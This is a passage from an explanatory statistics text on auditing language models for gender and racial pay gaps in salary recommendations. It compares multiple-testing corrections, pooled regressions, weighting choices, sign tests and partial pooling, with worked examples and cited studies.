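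A pay audit fits this theory only partly. Occupations don't overlap, because each reply belongs to only one, but the theory also assumes independent observations, and repeated names violate that assumption. Groups defined by race and gender can overlap, and a salary isn't binary, so neither condition holds for them. Cherian and Candès still expect the procedure to work in such cases, and their simulation supports this. They trained models to predict Californians' incomes and audited them 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes, with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate. Two of the three tasks broke the assumptions, but the actual rate stayed well under 10% in all three. With 100 observations, it was 4.5% in one task and 0.3% or less in the other two.

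Their certificates were less reliable in small samples. In one simulation with a 10% limit on the family-wise error rate, at least one false certificate appeared in 14.5% of trials with 100 observations and 17% with 400. The rate fell to 9.5% with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès also applied the flagging procedure to COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Earlier work had found that it wrongly labels Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. They tested dozens of combinations of race, sex and age for error rates at least five percentage points above average. The pattern of flags was more informative than their number would have been, since the flags fell on nearly every group under 25 and, among Black defendants, on the younger groups.

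*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bootstrap, which is slow, with empirical likelihood. To test a proposed value for the disparity, this method finds the most even weighting of the observations that would produce that value, and rejects the value if the weighting is still very uneven. It doesn't assume a normal distribution. In 2,000 simulated audits per setting, its 95% confidence regions contained the true disparities 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap. A simplified version took about two seconds to run a simulation that took 50 minutes with the bootstrap.

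To flag groups, they combined the method with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and kept false flags below 2% in every setting. This is weak evidence for an audit of 28 occupations, because the simulation had only two groups. In most settings both groups were within the tolerance or both were outside it, so the procedure seldom had to tell the two kinds apart.

A second paper from the same team comes much closer to a pay audit. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) simulated 1,000 observations in 26 separate groups, or about 38 per group, with a tolerance of 0.25. They tried four kinds of test, each followed by Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%, on normally distributed and strongly skewed data. The constrained empirical-likelihood test is designed to prevent false flags, while the two split versions are designed to miss as little as possible.

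The table's first two results columns give the chance of flagging at least one group when all 26 are exactly at the tolerance. The last two give the share of groups flagged when all 26 exceed it, by 0.25 in the normal data and 0.10 in the skewed data.

| Test used with Benjamini-Hochberg | Any false flag, normal data | Any false flag, skewed data | Power, normal data | Power, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
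| t-test | 3% | 0% | 25% | 28% |
| Constrained | 5% | 5% | 29% | 60% |
| Split | 27% | 37% | 32% | 56% |
| Adjusted split | 90% | 85% | 59% | 69% |

On skewed data, the t-test found fewer than half as many violations as the constrained test. Skew should be less of a problem in a pay audit, because the two groups' salaries are skewed in much the same way and most of the skew cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other.

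The two split tests fail, and their scores are not valid p-values at the tolerance. Tang and colleagues state that they claim no error control for them here. More generally, Benjamini-Hochberg assumes that the p-values it receives are valid, so correcting for 28 tests will not fix an auditor's p-values if they are too small because the test was wrong for the data.

### Choosing the family

The most serious practical objection to correction is that m depends on which tests the auditor groups into a family, so two auditors with identical data can flag different occupations. Suppose the auditor of the 28 invented p-values also tested a second model in the same occupations. The table shows how many of the first model's occupations remain significant.

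| Family | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model only (28 tests) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both models; the second has the same p-values (56 tests) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Both models; the second has no p-value below 0.05 (56 tests) | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Benjamini-Hochberg is less sensitive to the size of the family because it compares the number of small p-values with the number of tests. If both double, the threshold stays the same. But whether a result is flagged also depends on the other p-values in the family, and an auditor could exploit this. Adding ten occupations with p-values below 0.0001 to the original 28 would add eleven flags, one for each new occupation and one for the occupation with a p-value of 0.012, about which the auditor has learned nothing new.

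Many researchers correct within each experiment but not across experiments. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) do so in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They gave six small models job adverts in different styles and had each model play either a recruiter, who scored how well the job suited a candidate, or a job seeker, who scored their own interest. Two of their four experiments varied gender and two varied race. They applied the Bonferroni correction separately within each experiment, reasoning that each addressed its own research question.

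The paper's main gender result doesn't depend on how many tests the correction covers. Models playing recruiters gave women lower scores for adverts in competitive language than for adverts in cooperative language, with an adjusted p-value of 0.00007. The number of tests matters for a weaker result, that models playing male job seekers slightly preferred the competitive adverts. Its p-value is 0.010 after correction for two tests, so the uncorrected value is about 0.005. Correcting for the eight gender tests in the paper's main tables would give 0.04, and correcting for all 24 tests of gender and race would give 0.12.

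This result fails only under Bonferroni, so it doesn't depend on choosing a convenient family. Eighteen of the 24 tests have far smaller p-values, so Holm's method compares this one with a cutoff of 0.05/6, or 0.008, and it passes. Benjamini-Hochberg would keep it too. When many of the effects in a family are strong, a better correction makes the choice of family matter much less. A more serious doubt is that the result appeared only after the researchers adjusted for differences in how the models score. In the unadjusted scores, the corrected p-value was 0.096.

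Rubin's distinction between separate and combined claims applies here too. Correcting within each experiment is reasonable if the auditor draws a separate conclusion from each one, but a claim that at least one of six models underpays women in some occupation requires correcting across all six models' tests. The auditor should choose the family of tests before seeing any results, because otherwise it is too easy to pick one in which the interesting gap is significant.

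A similar dispute arose in a US age discrimination case, *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* (Third Circuit, 2017). Federal law protects workers aged 40 and over. Workers in their fifties and older claimed that a round of layoffs had hit them harder than younger colleagues. The workers' statistician found no significant difference in dismissals between employees over and under 40, but did find differences for older subgroups. The trial court excluded this testimony, and according to the legal commentary site Schachtman Law, one of the court's three reasons was the lack of a Bonferroni correction.

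The two sides disagreed about what the missing correction meant. According to Midpage's case summary, *Rudolph Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass*, the employer accused the statistician of data-snooping, or searching the data for a subgroup that gave the desired result. The workers replied that any flaw in the method affected how much weight the evidence deserved, not whether a jury could hear it. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the law allows claims by subgroups. It also overturned the exclusion of the statistician's testimony and sent the question of whether to admit it back to the trial court.

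The employer's worry is justified, because a statistician who tries cutoffs at 45, 50, 55 and 60 and reports only the strongest result has up to a 20% chance of finding a significant difference where none exists. But everyone over 60 is also over 55, 50 and 45, so the four tests largely overlap and a Bonferroni correction would be too strict. If the workers had chosen 50 as the cutoff before anyone looked at the data, there would have been only one test, and it would have needed no correction.

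Comparing everyone over 40 with everyone under 40 in a single test also avoids the problem, but it can hide discrimination. An employer that dismisses workers in their fifties and keeps those in their forties might easily pass it.

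## One pooled test across all occupations

Many readers of a pay audit, such as a regulator deciding whether to investigate or a company choosing between two models, want to know whether a model recommends different pay to men and women on average across occupations. A pooled test addresses that question directly. It produces a single p-value, so the usual 5% threshold needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and nobody has to decide which tests to correct together. It also estimates the size of the average gap, which a count of significant occupations does not.

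A pooled test is also better at detecting a small gap that is similar across occupations. In the earlier example, where the model had a gap of 0.2 standard deviations in all 28 occupations, separate tests would find only about 12 of the gaps. A pooled test on the same salaries would detect the average gap almost every time.

### The regression

The usual pooled test is a regression of log salary on group, with a separate intercept for each occupation:

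log(salary) = αⱼ + β × F + e.

Here αⱼ is the average log salary for male names in occupation j, F is 1 for a female name and 0 for a male one, and e is the remaining variation. The coefficient β is the average gap, and the null hypothesis is that β = 0. To turn β into a percentage, the auditor calculates 100 × (exp(β) − 1). For example, *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models' salary predictions for AI jobs and similar non-AI jobs, reports a coefficient of 0.0685, which means the ratio of predicted to actual pay was 7.1% higher for the AI jobs.

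Labour economists have long used equations like this to study workers' pay. Sage Computing's *To Conduct a Pilot Study for How Compensation Earning Data Could Be Collected* (2015), a report for the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, treats such a regression as the primary tool for detecting unequal pay. With real workers, the regression also has to control for education, experience and other legitimate reasons for differences in pay. Job title is a doubtful control, because an employer may discriminate by placing qualified people in lower-level jobs. An audit of a language model avoids both difficulties, because the auditor makes the candidates identical and chooses their occupations.

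The occupation intercepts are necessary because pay differs far more between jobs than between candidates for the same job. Suppose salaries vary by about 9% within an occupation, as in the paralegal example, and by about 40% between occupations. With 28 occupations and 160 names per group, a regression with intercepts has a standard error of about 0.18%, so a 1% gap is 5.5 standard errors from zero. Without intercepts, the differences between nurses' and surgeons' pay become part of the random noise, which raises the standard error to about 0.86%, and the same gap is not significant.

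Intercepts also prevent bias when the two groups are unevenly spread across occupations. Suppose surgeons earn $400,000 and everyone else earns $60,000. The model shows no gap in any occupation, but half of its replies about female surgeons are unusable. A regression without intercepts would show women earning about 3.3% less, only because fewer of the remaining replies about women concern surgeons.

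Gaps of this second kind can be very large. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) asked language models to choose between a man and a woman for 332,044 Indian job adverts. Even after each model's threshold was adjusted so that it chose women half the time, most models still chose women for lower-paid jobs, with a pay difference of about 9% for Llama 3.1 and 57% for Ministral. The models never recommended a salary, so the whole difference comes from who gets which job. A pay audit does not measure this form of bias, although it is serious.

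### Logs and standardised salaries

If the auditor averages the gaps in dollars, the best-paid occupations dominate. For example, if the model recommends 10% more for women among the same $400,000 surgeons ($40,000) and 2% less for women in 27 other occupations at $60,000 ($1,200), the average gap is $271 in favour of women. In logs, women receive about 1.6% less on average, which better describes a model that recommends less for women in 27 of the 28 occupations. Surgeons also account for about 62% of the variance of the average dollar gap if salaries vary by the same percentage in every occupation.

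Standardised salaries are an alternative. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* standardised pay separately for each résumé, using the formula

standardised salary = (C − A)/σ,

where C is the recommended salary, A is the average for that résumé, and σ is the typical spread within a gender group. Afterwards, every résumé counts equally in the average.

Dividing by the spread can make a small pay gap look large when a model gives nearly the same figure to everyone in an occupation. A $200 gap is 0.5 standard deviations if the standard deviation of salaries is $400, while a $2,000 gap is only 0.2 if the standard deviation is $10,000, even though the worker loses more. Logs are usually better for a pay audit because they let the gap be reported as a percentage of salary, which people understand.

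### Choosing the weights

The coefficient β is a weighted average of the gaps in the individual occupations:

β = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ,

where dⱼ is the gap in log salary in occupation j and the weights add up to 1. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Multisite or Block-Randomized Trials* gives a formula for these weights. It concerns experiments that researchers repeat in several schools, but a pay audit has the same structure, with occupations in place of schools. Each weight is proportional to n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of observations in the occupation and p is the share with female names.

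With 160 names of each gender in every occupation, all the weights equal 1/28, and the regression gives the simple average of the 28 gaps. If half the female replies were missing in one occupation, that occupation's gap would count two-thirds as much as each of the others.

Unequal group sizes can change the result considerably. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts to estimate that remote work raised pay by 13% to 14% in the jobs that were remote, and would raise it by 22% to 23% in the others. A regression gives one number between the two, and here it gave 84% of the weight to the remote jobs, although they were a small minority of the adverts. A pay audit can avoid this problem by using equal numbers of male and female names.

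Auditors can also choose the weights deliberately. The table shows three choices for an invented audit of four occupations, with 3 million nurses, 400,000 paralegals, 1 million accountants and 50,000 surgeons in the workforce. Negative gaps mean lower pay for women. Precision weights are proportional to 1/SE², so occupations with more precise estimates get more weight.

| Occupation | Gap | Standard error | Equal weight | Precision weight | Employment weight |
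|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −0.5% | 1.0% | 25% | 16% | 67% |
| Paralegal | −2.0% | 0.5% | 25% | 64% | 9% |
| Accountant | −3.0% | 1.0% | 25% | 16% | 22% |
| Surgeon | −6.0% | 2.0% | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| Average gap | | | −2.9% | −2.1% | −1.3% |
| Standard error of average | | | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The largest average is more than twice the smallest, and the employment-weighted one is not significant. None of the three is wrong, because each set of weights represents "a particular population" (*Robust Inference for Weighted Estimands*, 2026). In a pay audit, equal weights give the gap in a random occupation, while employment weights give the gap for a random worker. *Robust Covariate Adjustment in Multi-Center Randomized Trials* (2025) makes the same point about hospitals, where equal weights give the effect at a random hospital and weighting by size gives the effect on a random patient.

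Equal weights suit a study of how the model behaves across different kinds of work. To estimate how much harm the model could do to the workforce, it is better to weight by employment, though a company could use its own numbers of hires instead. Precision weights give the smallest standard error, but they are harder to justify as a description of the model because, if the gaps differ between occupations, the average depends on how much the model's salaries vary within each job, which is unrelated to how much the job matters.

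The choice of weights can change the pooled estimate. *An Applied Researcher's Guide to Estimating Effects From Multisite Individually Randomized Trials* (Miratrix, Weiss and Henderson, 2021) compared methods of analysis on 12 large trials. According to EGAP, averaging over people and averaging over sites sometimes gave substantially different results, while the choice of statistical method for a given average usually mattered less. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, giving every group of matched jobs equal weight raised the main estimate from 7.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

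If a model treats men and women alike in every occupation, the true average pay gap is zero whatever the weights. All three choices of weights therefore give a valid test of that null hypothesis, as long as the auditor picks one before seeing the results. Trying all three and reporting the most significant result brings back the multiple-testing problem.

### The gain in precision

Suppose the 28 estimated gaps are independent and each has standard error s. The variance of a sum of independent estimates is the sum of their variances, so the sum of the gaps has variance 28s² and standard error s√28. Dividing by 28 to get the average gives

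SE of the average = s√28/28 = s/√28 ≈ s/5.3.

With 160 names per group, s is about 0.11 standard deviations, so the average gap has a standard error of about 0.021. The smallest significant average gap is about 0.04 standard deviations, or $250 in the paralegal example, compared with $1,320 for one occupation. The auditor would need 4,480 names per group to measure the gap among paralegals alone this precisely.

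The table compares the power of three approaches when every occupation has the same true gap. The middle column is the fairest comparison with the pooled test because it gives the chance that at least one of the 28 Bonferroni-corrected tests is significant.

| True gap in every occupation (SD) | One uncorrected test | At least one of 28 Bonferroni tests | Pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 10% | 66% |
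| 0.1 | 14% | 30% | over 99% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 93% | over 99% |

The best argument for pooling is that separate tests can rarely detect a small gap that runs through every occupation, yet such a gap could affect everyone who uses the model. If the same names appear in every occupation, the 28 estimates are not independent, and the true gain from pooling is smaller than 5.3.

The standard error also applies only to the average over these 28 occupations. An auditor who treats them as a sample of all jobs needs a larger standard error, because a different sample might have included jobs with bigger or smaller gaps.

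Sage Computing lists wrongly combining distinct groups among the grounds on which opponents attack pay regressions in court. Occupation intercepts allow pay levels, but not pay gaps, to differ between jobs, so the average gap may not describe any particular job well. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, which tested models from 2023 and 2024, the largest gap was 11 cents on the dollar, from Mistral's recommendations in consulting, while the gap across all fields together was under 3 cents. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, as *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* notes.

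### Pay advice from four models

The 2026 audit by Born and colleagues shows both the strength of a pooled test and the difficulty of choosing weights. In their first study, which was exploratory, they sent 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice, modelled on how professionals had used an AI negotiation coach in executive courses. The candidate was a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, and a marketing manager, an information systems manager or a management consultant. Recommendations averaged $2,408 higher for men (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720) and were higher for men in all six combinations of occupation and age.

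The researchers preregistered the second study, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They sent 80,000 queries, split equally among Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The names that signalled gender were all stereotypically White. Each model recommended a target salary and a range to negotiate within, then ranked 25 terms of employment by priority.

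Born and colleagues pooled the four models in a regression with an intercept for each model, just as a pooled test of occupations has one for each occupation. Men received $5,820 more on average (95% confidence interval $5,547 to $6,092). The researchers warn that this figure is sensitive to how they weight the models, because the separate gaps differ widely, with Llama's at $1,594 and Claude's at $15,915. They therefore emphasise the gap's consistent direction and the separate results instead.

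The pooled gap of $5,820 depends heavily on which models are included and how they are weighted. Each model received 20,000 queries, so the pooled gap should be close to the simple average of the four models' gaps. The two gaps not quoted here must then average about $2,900, and without Claude the pooled gap would fall to about $2,500. An average weighted by the number of people who ask each model for salary advice could fall anywhere between $1,594 and $15,915. The confidence interval, which extends less than $300 either side of the estimate, covers only the randomness in the replies, not the choice of models or weights.

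Every model also gave men a wider negotiating range, by $2,961 on average. For the 25 employment terms, the researchers used separate tests with a Bonferroni correction to find which terms differed. The models gave 10 terms higher priority for women, led by remote work and parental leave, and 14 higher priority for men, led by stock options and relocation assistance. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. These differences closely matched how 500 US adults rated the terms as typical of a breadwinner or a caregiver.

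### The sign test

The simplest pooled test counts how many gaps favour men and how many favour women, regardless of their size. If a model treats men and women alike, each occupation's observed gap is as likely to favour men as women. The physician John Arbuthnot used this reasoning in 1710, when he noted that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years.

Suppose an audit of 28 occupations finds lower pay for women in 21 and higher pay in 7, whether or not each gap is significant. About 1.68 million of the 2²⁸ (about 268 million) equally likely sequences of 28 coin tosses contain 21 or more heads, so the probability of a split at least this uneven in favour of men is 0.0063. Doubling it to allow for an equally uneven split in favour of women gives a p-value of 0.013. A split of 20 to 8 would also be significant, with a p-value of 0.036, but 19 to 9 would not, with a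 p-value of 0.087.

The sign test needs no standard errors, logs or assumptions about how salaries are distributed, and a reader can apply it to any chart that shows all the gaps. A few very well-paid jobs cannot dominate the result. But because the test ignores size, it counts a gap of $20 the same as a gap of $20,000 and has less power than the regression. With 160 names per group and a true gap of 0.05 standard deviations in every occupation, the sign test detects the gap 40% of the time, compared with 66% for the regression. If the true gap is 0.1 standard deviations, the sign test detects it 94% of the time. Like the regression, it overstates the evidence if shared names make the gaps correlated across occupations.

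The sign test also has little power when there are few gaps. All six conditions in the first study by Born and colleagues favoured men, which gives a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. All four models in the second study also favoured men, but the p-value is only 2/16, or 0.125, even though each model's own gap was far larger than chance could explain.

If a paper reports only some of its pay gaps, readers cannot apply a sign test to the whole audit. The charts by Nghiem and colleagues show only significant gaps. For Llama 3, 11 of the 12 gaps shown favour men. A sign test on those 12 gives a p-value of 0.006, but it leaves out the other 16 occupations. For the result to be significant across all 28, at least nine of the 16 missing gaps would also have to favour men.

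## Estimating every occupation's gap together

With partial pooling, the auditor estimates a gap for each of the 28 occupations, using the other 27 to judge how much of each estimate is likely to be noise. Separate tests instead consider each occupation alone, while a pooled test combines them all into one question. If most occupations have gaps of around 0.5%, an estimate of 3% from a small sample is probably too high, and partial pooling moves it toward the average.

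### The two-level model

The first level describes measurement error. The estimated gap in occupation j is the true gap plus noise:

dⱼ = δⱼ + εⱼ,

where dⱼ is the estimate, δⱼ is the true gap, and the noise εⱼ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation sⱼ, the estimate's ordinary standard error.

The second level describes how the true gaps differ between occupations:

δⱼ = μ + uⱼ,

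where μ is the mean gap and uⱼ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ (the Greek letter tau). So τ measures heterogeneity. If τ is zero, every occupation has the same true gap, and the pooled average is the best estimate for all of them. If τ is much larger than the standard errors, the occupations reveal little about one another, and the separate estimates need almost no adjustment.

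Between these extremes, the auditor needs a formula. The noise is independent of the true gaps, so their variances add up, and the estimates vary around μ with variance τ² + s². Only τ² of that comes from real differences. On average, therefore, only a fraction

B = τ²/(τ² + s²)

of an estimate's distance from the mean is real, and the revised gap is

μ + B × (d − μ).

Suppose an audit estimates that men receive 3% more in one occupation, with a standard error of 1%, and that μ and τ are both 0.5%. Then B is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, and the revised gap is 0.5 + 0.2 × (3 − 0.5) = 1.0%.

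Statisticians use the term shrinkage for this pull toward the mean. Shrinkage also reduces the standard error from s to s√B, about 0.45% here, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.9%. A Bonferroni correction for 28 tests would instead leave the estimate at 3% and widen the interval to between −0.12% and 6.12%.

### Estimating the spread of true gaps

In practice, the auditor has to estimate μ and τ from the same 28 gaps, an approach called empirical Bayes. The auditor can use the average of the estimated gaps to estimate μ. Estimating τ takes more care, because the estimated gaps tend to vary more than the true ones.

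Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examine this problem for models whose accuracy differs between groups of people. They show that the expected variance of the estimates is the true variance plus the average squared standard error. The remedy is to subtract the second part:

τ² = variance of the estimated gaps − average of the squared standard errors.

If 28 estimated gaps have a standard deviation of 1.12% and each has a standard error of 1%, then τ² is 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, and τ is 0.5%. Without subtracting the squared standard error, an auditor would report a spread of 1.12%, more than twice the true one. When the subtraction gives a negative number, the usual practice is to set τ to zero.

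The table applies the two formulas to the invented audit of four occupations from the section on pooled tests. Negative gaps mean lower pay for women. The average gap is −2.9% and τ is about 2.0%.

| Occupation | Estimated gap | Standard error | B | Revised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −0.5% | 1.0% | 0.79 | −1.0% |
| Paralegal | −2.0% | 0.5% | 0.94 | −2.1% |
| Accountant | −3.0% | 1.0% | 0.79 | −3.0% |
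| Surgeon | −6.0% | 2.0% | 0.49 | −4.4% |

The surgeons' gap moves furthest because it is both the least precise estimate and the furthest from the mean.

Other measures of spread have the same upward bias. The range, from the largest gap to the smallest, is especially misleading because it grows with the number of occupations. If a model has no gaps and each of 28 estimates has a standard error of 1%, the range averages 4 percentage points. The auditor could truthfully report that the estimates run from 2% in favour of women to 2% in favour of men, and few readers would guess that this was all noise.

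The bootstrap does not solve the problem. In one simulation, Lum and colleagues gave 100 groups of 50 people the same true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero, and calculated bootstrap intervals for that variance. In 1,000 repetitions, none of the intervals contained zero, even when they subtracted the noise as above. The bootstrap resamples data that already contain noise and so adds noise a second time. When they corrected for both layers of noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

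The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. They trained a program to predict from census records whether people earned over $50,000, then compared how often it recognised high earners in different racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated definite differences between groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. Some groups were tiny, and the oldest made up only 0.1% of the test data.

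Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found a related error in an early draft of their own paper, *AgentFairBench*. In their benchmark, models decide on job applications, loans and medical cases, and each case is presented under names from six groups defined by race and gender. In the draft, they divided the range of the six scores by the difference between two runs of an identical prompt, and took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity.

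But the range of six random numbers is, on average, larger than the range of two. For normally distributed noise, it averages 2.53 standard deviations with six draws and 1.13 with two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even if the names made no difference. With 28 occupations in place of six groups, it would be about 3.6. A fair comparison would use the range across six runs of an identical prompt. Across 40 combinations of model, task and prompt style, the original ratio was above 1 in 32 and the corrected ratio in 10.

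The range can also miss a real difference. Morla and colleagues separately tested whether some groups scored consistently higher than others. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, they found such differences in four of 34 combinations, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, which was too little to widen the range noticeably.

An auditor who has the individual salaries can estimate the mean gap, the spread and every occupation's gap in one step by adding a term to the pooled regression:

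log(salary) = αⱼ + (β + uⱼ) × F + e.

As before, β is the average gap and F marks a female name. The new term uⱼ, called a random slope, is the difference between occupation j's gap and the average, and its standard deviation is τ. Standard statistical software fits this mixed model and reports the shrunken gaps. Nghiem and colleagues fitted their mixed model separately in each occupation, so data from one occupation did not affect the estimated gap in another.

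### The case against a separate correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that researchers who fit a two-level model seldom also need to correct for multiple tests. Gelman and colleagues rarely believe that an effect in social science is exactly zero, so they see little point in guarding against false positives in the strict sense. They worry more about estimates that have the wrong sign or are far too large. A Bonferroni correction doesn't improve such estimates, because it only widens the intervals around them.

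Their best-known example is a set of experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American college admission test, in eight high schools. The separate estimates ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 28, with standard errors of 9 to 18. Partial pooling narrowed the range to gains of 5 to 11 points, and the estimate for the school with the largest gain fell from 28 to 11.

To see how reliable each method was, Gelman and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of eight schools with these standard errors and made all 28 pairwise comparisons in each set. They did this twice, first with true effects that varied a little and then with effects that varied more.

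| | Separate estimates | Two-level model |
|---|---|---|
| True effects vary by 5 points: comparisons significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Of these, correct sign | 63% | 89% |
| True effects vary by 10 points: comparisons significant | 12% | 3% |
| Of these, correct sign | 86% | 96% |

When the true effects varied little, separate estimates produced at least one significant comparison in 47% of the simulations, and more than a third of all significant comparisons had the wrong sign. The two-level model produced at least one significant comparison in 5% of the simulations. It was more reliable because it yielded far fewer significant results, as a classical correction would.

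Unlike a classical correction, partial pooling adapts to the data. When true differences are large compared with the noise, B is close to 1 and the estimates barely change. Gelman and colleagues show this with US states' average mathematics scores. Their two-level model identified more differences with confidence than the official analysis, which controlled the false discovery rate.

The simulation compares schools with each other, which would correspond to asking whether a model's pay gap is larger for surgeons than for nurses. Partial pooling always makes such comparisons more conservative. With a standard error of 1% and τ of 0.5%, estimates of 3% and −1% differ by 2.8 standard errors before shrinkage and 1.3 afterwards.

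When each gap is tested against zero, however, partial pooling can detect gaps in more occupations than uncorrected tests do. This can happen in a pay audit with a clear average gap, because partial pooling pulls estimates toward that average. Suppose the mean gap is 2%, τ is 0.5%, and one occupation has an estimated gap of 0.5% with a standard error of 1%. Alone, this estimate is far from significant. Partial pooling revises it to 1.7%, with an interval from about 0.8% to 2.6%, which excludes zero.

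Gelman and colleagues found a similar pattern in a trial of support for premature and underweight babies at eight sites. When they divided the babies by birth weight, four of the Bonferroni intervals included zero, while none of the two-level intervals came close to it.

### Objections to partial pooling

The main objection to partial pooling is that, because it borrows evidence from other occupations, it does not guarantee an error rate for occupations that truly have no gap. Suppose the mean gap is 1%, τ is 0.5% and the standard error is 1%. The interval for such an occupation would then lie entirely above zero in about 35% of audits, whereas a separate test would give a significant result in 5%. If the mean gap were 0.5%, the rate under partial pooling would be below 1%.

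The model's 95% figure is an average over occupations whose gaps follow the assumed distribution. When the mean of that distribution is 1%, few of them would have a gap near zero. An average is enough for someone who wants accurate estimates overall, but it is less satisfactory for a company accused of underpaying female nurses on evidence that comes mostly from surgeons and lawyers. Bonferroni's guarantee does not depend on the gaps in other occupations.

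The premise that effects are never exactly zero is weaker in audits of language models than in social science, because a model that recommends $65,000 for every paralegal has a gap of exactly zero. Gelman and colleagues themselves accept that exact zeros make sense in genetics, and say a classical correction for multiple comparisons "may not be such a bad idea" when true differences are tiny. Their example is a study reporting that very attractive parents have more daughters. Its p-value was 0.015, but the researcher could have made about 20 such comparisons, and real differences in sex ratios are usually below one percentage point.

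The normal distribution is a further assumption, and it fails badly if one occupation differs greatly from the rest. Suppose a model has a 5% gap for surgeons and none in the other 27 occupations, and every standard error is 1%. The formula for τ gives about 0.9%, so an accurate estimate of 5% for surgeons shrinks to about 2.5%. An auditor can instead assume a distribution that allows for extreme values, but 28 noisy estimates give little evidence about which distribution is right.

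Even τ is hard to estimate when there are few occupations. In the table of four occupations, a 95% confidence interval for τ runs from zero to about 8.5%, so the revised gaps depend on a poorly known value. With 28 occupations, standard errors of 1% and a true τ of 0.5%, the subtraction formula still gives zero in about a quarter of audits, and all 28 revised gaps are then identical. The most likely value of τ for the eight schools was also zero. Gelman and colleagues avoid the problem with a fully Bayesian analysis, which averages over all plausible values of τ instead of choosing one. With few groups, however, the results depend partly on what the analyst assumed about τ beforehand.

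Finally, the model treats the occupations as interchangeable, which assumes the auditor has no reason to expect a larger gap in one than in another. An auditor who expects larger gaps in male-dominated jobs should add the share of women in each occupation to the second level. Each estimate then moves toward the gap predicted for occupations with a similar share of women instead of toward the overall mean. Modeling becomes difficult when an audit crosses occupations with several races and genders, and Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that such structures need more research.

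### Discrimination at 108 large employers

The closest large application is a study of real employers, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. They sampled up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent most jobs four pairs of applications. In each pair, one application had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively white name. They measured whether the employer contacted the applicant within 30 days, not pay, but the statistical problem is the same, with companies in place of occupations.

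Employers contacted Black applicants 2.1 percentage points less often on average. After the researchers subtracted the noise, the gap's standard deviation across companies was 1.9 points. They checked this by comparing each company's gap in one wave of applications with its gap in the others. Noise is independent between waves, so only real differences between companies can make their gaps match across waves. This method gave a standard deviation of 1.7 points. An auditor of a language model could run the same check with two separate sets of names.

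The average gender gap across companies was close to zero, but the standard deviation was 2.7 points, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

Kline and colleagues estimated the shape of the distribution of true gaps rather than assuming it was normal. They found a long tail of severe discriminators, with a fifth of the companies accounting for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The company with the strongest evidence against it, in the auto sector, had an estimated gap of 9.5 points with a standard error of 2.0. Using the estimated distribution reduced that gap to 8.4 points, whereas the simple shrinkage formula would have reduced it to about 5.5.

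To decide which companies discriminated at all, they used John Storey's variant of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Storey's method estimates how many companies do not discriminate, whereas the original allows for the possibility that none do. If a company has no gap, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Companies with a gap tend to have small p-values, so nearly all the large ones should come from companies without a gap. About 19 of the 108 p-values were above 0.55, which implies that at most 39% of the companies had no gap.

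Using that estimate, the researchers flagged 23 companies at a false discovery rate of 5% and expected about one of them to be a false positive. The original procedure would have flagged 15 from the same p-values.

The choice of test affects the list of flagged companies more than it affects the estimated spread. The 23 companies come from one-sided tests, which look only for discrimination against Black applicants. Two-sided tests flagged eight. When the researchers calculated p-values by randomly reshuffling the race labels, the one-sided tests flagged 35 and the two-sided tests 24. For gender, their main method flagged only one company, although gender gaps varied more between companies than racial gaps did. Most companies had gender gaps near zero, so the method required stronger evidence to flag one. The experiment showed that some companies discriminated by gender, but it could rarely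 identify which ones.

Ranking is harder still. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, warn that even rankings based on shrunken estimates can contain many mistakes. They instead sorted 97 of the companies into a few grades, using a rule that gives a wrong ordering four times the weight of a right one. For any two companies, the rule requires at least 80% confidence that one discriminates more than the other.

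This produced three grades, which explained about 19% of the variation in racial gaps. When Kline and colleagues added each company's industry to the second level of the model, they got four grades, which explained 47% of the variation, and they expected only about 5% of pairs of companies to be ranked in the wrong order. The five companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants.

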